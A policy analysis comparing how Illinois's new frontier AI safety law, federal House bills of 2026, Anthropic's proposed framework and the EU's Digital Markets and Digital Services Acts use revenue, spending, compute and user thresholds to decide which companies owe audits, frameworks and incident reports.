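Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds as California and New York, and counts affiliates' revenue the same way. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until January 1, 2028.

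Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. If a developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes large on January 1, 2029, and the audit duty begins on April 1, 2029. The 90-day delay applies only to the audit, so the developer's framework is still due on January 1.

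Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

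Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audits examine model risks and mitigations, which may overstate what the law requires. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements, and assesses its internal controls. As in California, developers set their own standards, so a company could pass by following a weak framework, although readers of the audit might notice how little the framework required.

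Illinois's audit clause closely follows the one in New York's early draft, including the 90 days. New York's draft based the requirement on training spending, so the laboratory that had spent $300 million would have needed an audit. Illinois bases it on revenue, which exempts the laboratory. The laboratory must still publish the basic report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers, and New York's Act has no such protection. But the Illinois Act sets no civil penalty for smaller developers that break these rules.

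OpenAI and Anthropic, which would need audits, both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who can be an auditor, what the audit covers and how confidential information is protected. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Large developers may find an audit affordable, and one that confirms their claims could help them win customers. Their support is little evidence of what an audit would cost a company a tenth of their size.

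### Three sets of duties at one threshold

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models in all of them. Because the states share a threshold, the exemption is effectively national too, and a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on three sets of duties at once.

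| New at $500 million | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

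Suppose that the framework and reports cost $2 million a year, as before, the audit costs $3 million, and New York's assessment is $1.5 million. Crossing the threshold then costs $6.5 million a year before Illinois charges its own fee. That is 1.3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.4 percent for the framework and reports alone. Turning away $50 million in sales to stay exempt would save the company money only if it earned less than 13 cents of profit per dollar on those sales.

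The alignment that Hochul sought makes the law simpler to follow, but it also gives companies more reason to stay under the threshold. Few growing companies would turn customers away to do so, but delaying a few contracts until January could now postpone the upper-tier duties in all three states. If the states had used different measures, a company would have had to limit its revenue for one state and its training budget for another.

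Audits strengthen the case for some exemption. Writing a framework once and then updating it may not seriously burden a small laboratory, but the laboratory would have to pay for an audit every year, and its engineers would have to spend time answering the auditor's questions. Auditing every frontier developer at once could also be difficult if there are as few outside specialists as Brundage and colleagues estimate.

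But the audit duty also makes a mistaken exemption more serious. When upper-tier developers mainly had to publish documents, exempting a low-revenue laboratory with a dangerous model deprived the public of some information about it. From 2028, such an exemption will also leave Illinois with no independent check on whether the laboratory's public safety claims are true. A $3 million audit would equal 7.5 percent of revenue for the laboratory with $40 million in sales, but only 1 percent of its $300 million in training costs.

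Illinois could have set a separate test for audits. Heim and Koessler advise reserving expensive duties for models with specific evidence of risk. That would suggest requiring an audit when a developer's own tests found dangerous abilities, whatever its revenue, though this could discourage testing. A spending test would have covered well-funded laboratories before they had many customers. Illinois instead used the threshold it had taken from California, whose legislators had removed audits from their own bill before it passed.

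## Federal bills of 2026 and the turn to spending tests

The main House bill on frontier safety first used annual revenue to decide which developers it covered, as the three state laws do, but its sponsors later switched to a test based mainly on what a developer spends on AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first version on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced its frontier safety provisions, with the new spending test, as a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act.

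### The June draft and the laboratory with no revenue

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer is one with revenue above $500 million. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the large frontier developers.

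The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws have no counterpart to the $50 million floor. In California, a laboratory that trains a frontier model before it sells anything must publish a basic report on release and tell the state about serious incidents. Under the June draft, the same laboratory wouldn't count as a frontier developer. Even if it raised $3 billion and trained a model with 5×10^26 operations, it would have no duty to tell the government about the theft of the model's weights.

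The laboratory would also remain exempt for a time after its first sales. If it released a model in January 2027 and earned $400 million that year, it would owe its first report in 2028, because the draft uses the previous year's revenue. The draft protects employees of AI companies who report violations of federal AI law, but employees of a laboratory with almost no duties under that law would have few violations to report.

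### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, drops the revenue floor for the lowest tier and adds spending to the tests for the upper two tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size test, over the past 36 months and including affiliates | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, beyond training or starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model at release; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
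| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration, with disclosure of owners and a fee; regular summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

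Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Representative Scott Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do. But the bill uses compute to determine whether a developer is covered and money to determine the extent of its duties, without measuring capability directly.

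The two upper tiers face different outside checks. The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, as in Illinois. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, assesses whether safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations within 14 days. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to adopt them, but it requires the regulator to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

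The June draft had required IVO reviews of every developer with revenue above $500 million a year. A company with revenue of $600 million a year and AI spending of $1 billion a year would have needed a review. The FRONTIER Act counts totals over 36 months, so the same company would have $1.8 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending. That puts it in the middle tier, where it needs only the compliance audit. The sponsors therefore extended the light duties to smaller developers and limited the IVO review, the heaviest duty, to fewer and larger companies.

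The lowest tier would require more of small developers than the states do. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. Frontier developers of every size would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. California, by contrast, has no civil penalty for a small developer that hides an incident.

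The reports on new models would contain little information about danger, however. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes every frontier developer as reporting on its model's capabilities and risk assessments. But the only assessments the bill requires in these reports are those a developer carried out under its safety framework, and developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework. A small developer without one could list the model's languages and intended uses and have no assessment to disclose. The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections, which could have brought out information about these companies.

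### What counts as AI development spending

The bill counts money that a company pays or owes for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the company treats the cost in its accounts. Companies usually spread the cost of equipment over several years. If a laboratory pays $900 million for chips to use in training and spreads the cost evenly over six years, its accounts show an expense of $150 million in the first year, but the bill counts the full $900 million when the laboratory incurs it.

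Computing that serves customers isn't on the list, so companies would have to divide the cost of shared equipment, and the bill doesn't specify how. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion on a data centre and uses it 40 percent of the time for training and the rest for answering customers' requests. If the cost is divided by hours of use, $600 million counts and the developer stays below $1 billion. If the full cost of everything bought with training in mind counts, the developer is well above $1 billion.

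Money spent on security and evaluation also counts toward the threshold, so a developer that tests its models more thoroughly reaches it slightly sooner. The effect is small compared with that of spending on chips, but leaving both items out of the total would easily remove it.

The wording on affiliates is a more serious problem. California's law counts companies that control the developer directly or through intermediaries, but the FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would count a grandparent company but not a parent that owns the developer directly. A court might well reject that reading because the result makes little sense, but a profitable company with a directly owned AI subsidiary could still argue that its revenue doesn't count.

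### The monthly test and the 90 days

Developers would check their tier on the first day of each month by adding up their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. The $50 million revenue threshold therefore averages less than $17 million a year, about a third of the June draft's floor. The spending thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion average about $333 million and $3.3 billion a year.

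A laboratory that begins spending $40 million a month on AI in January 2027 will have spent $1 billion by the end of January 2029. If its revenue over the period is above $50 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on February 1. Under California's calendar-year test, it can take nearly a year after crossing the threshold for a developer to gain that status.

Once the Act has been in force for a year, a newly large developer has 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. A company that first qualifies on May 1 must do all three by July 30. The delay also makes the monthly test more practical, because a company can't finish its April accounts by May 1. A very large developer has 90 days to hire an IVO, or until a year after the regulator licenses the first IVO with capacity for a client, whichever is later.

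The three-year window also keeps developers in the middle tier for longer after their spending falls. A developer that spends $1.5 billion in one year and then almost nothing can remain in the tier for about two more years if its revenue stays high enough. This avoids a weakness of California's test, under which one year of low revenue can end a developer's duty to follow a framework while its models remain in use. A company near $1 billion could still move in and out of the tier from month to month.

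Compliance costs give a developer little reason to cut its research to stay below the threshold. The middle tier costs $5 million a year plus the registration fee, assuming as before that the framework and reports cost $2 million a year and the audit costs $3 million. The $5 million is about 1.5 percent of $333 million in annual AI spending.

### Two billion dollars spent and no revenue

Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI in the past 36 months, has trained a model with 5×10^26 operations, and has no revenue or affiliates would be in the lowest tier. Its spending is twice what the middle tier requires, but that tier also has a revenue test, which the laboratory fails. The Act would therefore impose only its lightest duties on the laboratory, which the June draft did not cover.

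Those duties may require very little of the laboratory while it works in private. The report on a new model is due when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation. If the laboratory uses the model only in its own research, it has no model report to publish. It must still report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model in an emergency, because the bill's emergency powers cover frontier developers of every size. However, an IVO must alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours only if the developer is very large. For the laboratory with no revenue, the Secretary would depend on the company's own incident reports or a tip.

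If the laboratory starts selling, the gap closes sooner than it would under an annual revenue test. Suppose it releases a model in January 2028 and earns $5 million a month. By the end of November it has earned $55 million, so it becomes large on December 1 and must publish its framework by March 1, 2029. If it instead earned $60 million in the first month, it would become large on February 1, 2028, and have until May 1 to publish.

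A laboratory might reach $50 million in "gross revenues" without any sales, because the bill doesn't define the term. With $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest, it would earn $40 million a year and pass $50 million in 15 months. Accountants usually report interest separately from revenue, so the laboratory could reasonably argue that interest doesn't count, but a regulator could decide that it does.

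It is hard to see which developers need the $50 million revenue floor. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford $5 million a year for a framework and an audit. The bill treats internal use and stolen weights as sources of catastrophic risk, and both can occur at a laboratory without customers, so a lack of customers is a weak reason for an exemption. The floor also favours developers that spend heavily and give their models away, because they can have millions of users and almost no revenue.

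The top tier has the same problem. A developer with $12 billion in AI spending and $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need an IVO. A company that spends three times what it earns may be under more pressure to release quickly than a profitable one, so the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds.

### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower any of them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

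The instructions for setting the figures don't fit this limit. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developors that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a threshold in a law aimed at danger. The Under Secretary could conclude that 10^25 operations had become the right figure but have no power to adopt it.

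Spending thresholds are particularly vulnerable to falling development costs. Suppose the cost of reaching a certain dangerous ability halves every year. An ability that takes a $1 billion programme in 2026 would take $125 million by 2029. A developer spending that amount would fall far short of the middle tier, and raising the threshold would widen the gap. The Under Secretary might not be able to reverse a mistaken increase, because the bill gives only a power to raise the threshold.

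The one-way rule reassures startups. Critics of SB 1047 feared that California officials would lower the compute threshold and bring in small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, lowering the thresholds would take a new law. Raising them for inflation and cheaper hardware would also keep ordinary training runs out of the lowest tier. But section 3(f) is meant to cover everyone who can cause a catastrophe, and the one-way rule is a serious flaw for that purpose.

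### Preemption and the exempt developers

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override, or preempt, state law. The June draft would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date but covers fewer subjects. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets.

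The bill defines an "artificial intelligence developer" for this purpose as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, except companies that only deploy one. The definition has no compute or spending threshold, so preemption also protects developers that have no duties under federal law. A state could not require a company whose model was trained with 9×10^25 operations to disclose its tests for biological dangers, or require a safety framework from the laboratory with $2 billion in spending and no revenue.

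When a state exempts a developer, another state or Congress can still cover it. If a federal exemption were combined with this preemption clause, only a new act of Congress could cover the developer, since the Under Secretary can't lower the thresholds either. That would make badly set thresholds more harmful. Congress could protect startups from federal paperwork without shielding risky ones from state rules by limiting preemption to developers that have the matching federal duty.

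The bill preserves state laws of general application, state rules on how people and companies use AI, and state laws protecting children. California's protections for employees who report dangers are probably outside the three preempted subjects, so they could partly make up for the bill's lack of a whistleblower section.

Most of the early opposition to the June draft concerned preemption, and Hendrix lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO among the groups that objected. The trade associations BSA and ITIC supported the draft.

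### The case for regulating by spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest argument for a spending test a year before these bills. They advocate what they call entity-based regulation, in which the law covers large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses.

They object to regulating uses because the costs still reach developers. If every hospital and bank that uses a model has to document and assess it, fewer will buy it, and the developer loses customers. They also object to regulating models, because a model is no longer a complete system. Developers combine several models with other software and give them varying amounts of computing power, and the dangers can come from the combination. If a legislature describes today's risky model in law, engineers may soon build something equally risky that doesn't fit the description. Letting a regulator update the description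 helps only if the regulator can keep up.

A company changes more slowly than its products. American law already regulates at the company level in banking and insurance, where firms often introduce new and risky products. A bank supervisor can examine how a bank manages its lending without approving every loan. Similarly, an AI regulator could examine how a developer secures its model weights, tests unfinished models and uses them internally. Those practices cover the next model as well as the current one, including models the company never releases.

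Spending is a reasonable way to choose which companies the duties cover. Unlike revenue, it can identify a serious attempt to build a frontier model before the developer has customers. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid without weakening the developer's own research. A company can postpone a sale until January with little harm, but it may fall behind competitors if it postpones a training run.

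The FRONTIER Act takes only part of this advice. It still covers a developer only if the developer trains a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that spends $5 billion on AI and keeps every model at 9×10^25 has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover that company based on its spending alone. Their wording also counts money the company plans to spend in the current year, while the Act counts only past spending. Under the Act, a laboratory that has just raised $3 billion doesn't count as large until it has spent the first $1 billion, by which time it may have finished its main training run.

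Spending tests also have weaknesses that better drafting cannot fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a test misses a developer that approaches the frontier cheaply. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* argues that a threshold should correlate with the risk or benefit that a policy addresses. Spending does so only loosely. Two companies can spend the same amount and get very different models, because one pays more for chips or wastes more on failed experiments. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software also counts as AI development, though Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for frontier systems, not narrow ones.

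Requiring both a large model and heavy spending solves the carmaker problem, because the law would cover a carmaker only if it also trained a frontier model. But it makes the problem of low-spending developers worse, because the law then misses any developer that stays below either the compute or the spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by giving some duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and applying the financial tests only to the expensive duties.

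### Anthropic's "or" test

Anthropic proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework, published on June 10, 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Digital Applied gives the compute threshold as 10^25 operations, which is the same as the EU's threshold and a tenth of the American one.

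A laboratory with no revenue can still be covered because meeting either the revenue test or the research spending test is enough. Counting only revenue from AI excludes most companies from other industries. The research test is annual, so coverage depends on how a laboratory spreads its spending over time. One that spends $2 billion evenly over three years, or about $667 million a year, is exempt, but one that spends $1.2 billion of that total in the last year is covered.

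The table applies the different tests to four hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations.

| Developer | Three state laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory: no revenue; $2 billion of AI spending in three years, $1.2 billion of it on research last year | Lower tier | Exempt | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Growing laboratory: revenue of $60 million in three years, $40 million of it last year; AI spending of $1.2 billion, $600 million of it last year | Lower tier | Exempt | Large | Exempt |
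| Software company: revenue of $2 billion a year, $100 million of it from AI; AI spending of $100 million a year | Large | Large | Lowest tier | Exempt |
| Market leader: revenue of $8 billion in three years, $5 billion of it last year and all from AI; AI spending of $15 billion | Large | Large | Very large | Covered |

All four approaches put the market leader in their strictest group. They differ mainly on developers that spend heavily before they earn much. The FRONTIER Act has the lower spending threshold, $1 billion over 36 months, while Anthropic's framework covers developers that meet either a spending or a revenue threshold. A law that combined the lower spending threshold with the either/or test would give both laboratories the main duties, but its revenue threshold would have to be well above $50 million to keep the software company out of the upper tier.

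### Anthropic's draft bill and the charge from David Sacks

Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. According to Baker Botts, covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outside evaluators review them regularly.

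The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's coverage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, in which he asks whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he said the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

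He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, more than 30 models had reached it by mid-2025, and many startups could afford the chips for a training run that size. A law that used this figure alone would cover more startups every year.

Whether the bill would cover those startups also depends on its size test. The framework exempts a company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, even if its model used ten times the compute threshold. Baker Botts says the bill puts the framework's ideas into effect. Sacks's warning is correct if the bill relies on compute alone. If the bill also keeps the framework's size test, a typical startup with a 10^25 model would have no duties under it, and the warning would apply only if the startup became very large.

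His argument has some force even with the size test, because he says "eventually." As software companies add AI to all their products, they may eventually count most of their sales as AI revenue. An established software company with $600 million in sales could then meet the revenue test and, after training one fairly cheap model, owe the full set of duties despite being many years from the frontier. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would delay this, and covering only companies that spend a minimum amount on AI would mostly prevent it.

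Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarises the charge: Anthropic is using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would remove startups and open-source developers as competitors. A size test of $500 million or $1 billion makes the rules unlikely to do this directly, since the duties would fall on Anthropic and its richest rivals. The rules could still affect startups that build on a covered company's open models, as startup investors argued about SB 1047.

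Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence and a model would be harder to block, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. He nonetheless called the proposal "pretty reasonable", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

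Part of this argument concerned the thresholds for government intervention, which are separate from those that decide which developers owe duties. The Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended these figures as California's but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. His statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also promised new wording on preemption that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators. His four points of criticism did not include the size test or the 10^25 figure.

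### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, with a floor vote on a combined package in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Bills that have not become law lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless the outgoing members pass H.R. 9925 in their last weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

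By then, Trahan was preparing a new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. The reported changes do not include new revenue, spending or compute thresholds.

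But the change to preemption could matter as much as a new threshold. If states may be stricter, they could require a framework from the laboratory with $2 billion in spending and no revenue, even while federal law leaves it in the lowest tier. The effect would depend largely on how the final text compares strictness. California's law is stricter than the FRONTIER Act for a software company with high revenue and little AI spending, but more lenient for a growing laboratory with low revenue and high AI spending. A court would therefore have no obvious way to decide whether California's law as a whole is "less stringent," so the bill would need to make the comparison duty by duty or developer by developer.

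The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

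California's Department of Technology is due to complete its first review of the state's definitions by January 1, 2027. Unless Congress acts in December, federal spending thresholds will still exist only in pending bills at that time.

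## The Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act as models for tiers

Two European Union laws on digital platforms count users to measure size, which no American law or bill on frontier AI does. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms can treat the businesses and customers who depend on them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other harms that spread through online services. Both reserve their heaviest duties for a small number of very large services. Companies have contested the results in court since 2023, so the two laws show how well size tests withstand legal challenges.

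### The gatekeeper test

The DMA's duties fall on gatekeepers, companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three requirements for this status. Proving them case by case would be slow, so the law presumes each one from figures:

- A company has a significant impact on the EU market if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
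- Its service is an important gateway if it had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- Its position is entrenched if the service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years.

The market value option covers companies that investors value highly before they earn much. If a company has no listed shares, the DMA uses an equivalent estimate. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no similar option. A private laboratory worth €80 billion with no revenue would meet the DMA's financial test but stay below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. It still wouldn't be a gatekeeper, because it would have no users.

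The three-year condition makes the test slow. Suppose a company worth €100 billion runs a video service that first meets the user thresholds in 2024 and meets them again in 2025 and 2026. The company must notify the European Commission within two months, by about the end of February 2027. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the company has another six months to comply. Its duties begin in about November 2027, almost four years after the start of 2024.

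A company can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification. It must show that it "exceptionally" fails to meet the requirements even though its figures meet the thresholds, and the Commission can reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption.

The Commission must also designate a company that meets the three requirements but not all of the numerical thresholds. It considers factors such as how hard it would be for users to switch and how much data the company holds. An entrenched position only has to be foreseeable, so the Commission can designate a fast-growing service before it has spent three years above the thresholds.

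### Services that passed the numbers without designation

The Commission can respond to a rebuttal in three ways, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*. It can accept the arguments at once, as it did in 2023 for Samsung's web browser. It can reject them at once, as it did for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Or it can open a market investigation to check them.

The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's messaging service iMessage on 5 September 2023. On 12 February 2024 it decided not to designate Apple for the service, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). It made the same decision about Microsoft's search engine Bing that day. Both companies had argued that their services weren't important gateways, regardless of how many people used them.

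These cases suggest that the right to rebut works in practice, at least for large companies with good lawyers. The investigations took about five months, during which neither service owed gatekeeper duties. For a competition law, that delay is a modest drawback if it avoids regulating the wrong service.

### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance accepted that it met the numerical thresholds, which Lawyers Week's *CJEU Digital Markets Act the General Court dismisses the action* lists as ByteDance's global market value, TikTok's users in the EU, and the number of years TikTok had been above the user threshold. But ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger without an entrenched position. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*, reports ByteDance's complaint that the designation would protect the real gatekeepers from newer competitors. The General Court, the lower of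 the EU's two courts, dismissed the case in July 2024 because ByteDance hadn't substantiated its arguments well enough.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which held a hearing in May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer argued that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. According to Courthouse News, the Commission treated TikTok's rapid growth as a reason for designation, because the law is meant to apply before a platform becomes too strong to restrain.

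On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court, recommended that it rule against ByteDance. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* notes that the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases. According to the article, a ruling was expected in the coming months, but none had been reported by December.

Biondi's opinion would make the presumption hard to rebut. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, ByteDance wanted doubts about the presumption to be enough to force an investigation. Biondi would require the Commission to investigate only if the company's arguments were "genuinely compelling", and the company would have to submit all its material with its notification. Schrepel points out that ordinary European competition law instead puts the burden of proof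 on the authority and gives companies more time to produce evidence.

The ruling could also matter for AI developers, because the AI Act's right to rebut its compute presumption is worded much like the DMA's, although it omits the word "manifestly". If the Court applied Biondi's reasoning to the AI Act, a startup would have to submit its full case with its notification, possibly before it had a model to test, whereas ByteDance had several years of data on how people used TikTok.

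### What Meta and Apple won and lost

Meta did better than ByteDance because the General Court annulled its designation for Facebook Marketplace in June 2026, though it upheld the one for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission had relied only on data from the previous three years and ignored changes from the end of July 2023, about five weeks before its decision. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission had also failed to explain its reasoning properly.

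The judgment had little practical effect because it annulled Marketplace's designation more than a year after Meta's duties for the service had ended. Meta had six months to comply after the designation in September 2023, so the duties began in March 2024. They ended in April 2025, when Marketplace came off the list because it no longer had enough business users, as a Commission spokesperson told Agence Europe in *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

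Apple lost its case over the App Store in July 2026. It argued that its stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were five separate services, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The General Court treated them as one service because they all connect app developers with users.

A user threshold for AI would raise a similar question about whether to count users of each model version or of the whole service. If a developer has 60 million users spread evenly over four versions, each version has 15 million. A threshold of 45 million would then cover the developer only if the regulator counted users of the whole service.

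### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The DMA puts a company either inside or outside its regime. The DSA has several levels, which makes it a closer parallel to the tiers in American AI laws. Its top tier covers services that reach about 10 percent of the EU's population each month, currently 45 million people (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

| Type of provider | Size test | Main duties | Main enforcer |
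|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small enterprise running a platform | Fewer than 50 staff, and turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million | Basic duties, such as letting people report illegal content; exempt from most platform duties | National authorities |
| Ordinary platform | Above the small-enterprise limits but below 45 million monthly EU users | Also a complaints system and clear labels on advertising | National authorities |
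| Very large platform or search engine | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Also yearly assessments of systemic risks, measures to reduce them, and independent audits | European Commission |

Under the DSA, a company that outgrows the small-enterprise limits keeps its exemption for another 12 months, unless its service is designated as very large. California's SB 53 has no such transition for developers that pass $500 million in revenue. A service leaves the DSA's top tier only after a full year below 45 million users, so a brief drop in users doesn't change its tier.

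The DSA's most useful feature for AI law is that a small company with a huge audience loses its small-enterprise exemption once the Commission designates its service as very large, however low its staff numbers or turnover. The three American state laws, by contrast, excuse low-revenue developers from the main duties no matter how much compute they used. An AI law modelled on the DSA would exempt a small developer from routine duties but withdraw the exemption if its model met a test for severe risk.

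The DSA's user threshold also has a clearer basis than 10^25 operations. It is set at 10 percent of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 percent. Nobody has found a similar basis for a compute threshold, since there is no known share of the largest training run at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Disputes over how to count users

Companies and the Commission have disagreed about user numbers by a factor of two or more, even though these numbers seem easier to establish than training compute. The DSA requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months. It also allows the Commission to prescribe a counting method, but the Commission hasn't done so.

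Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers. It is a platform under the DSA only because of the other sellers' sales, so it argued that its user count should include only people who saw those sellers' goods, about 30 million a month. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen the other sellers' information. Zalando said it would appeal, and Peers still listed it among the designated companies in October 2026.

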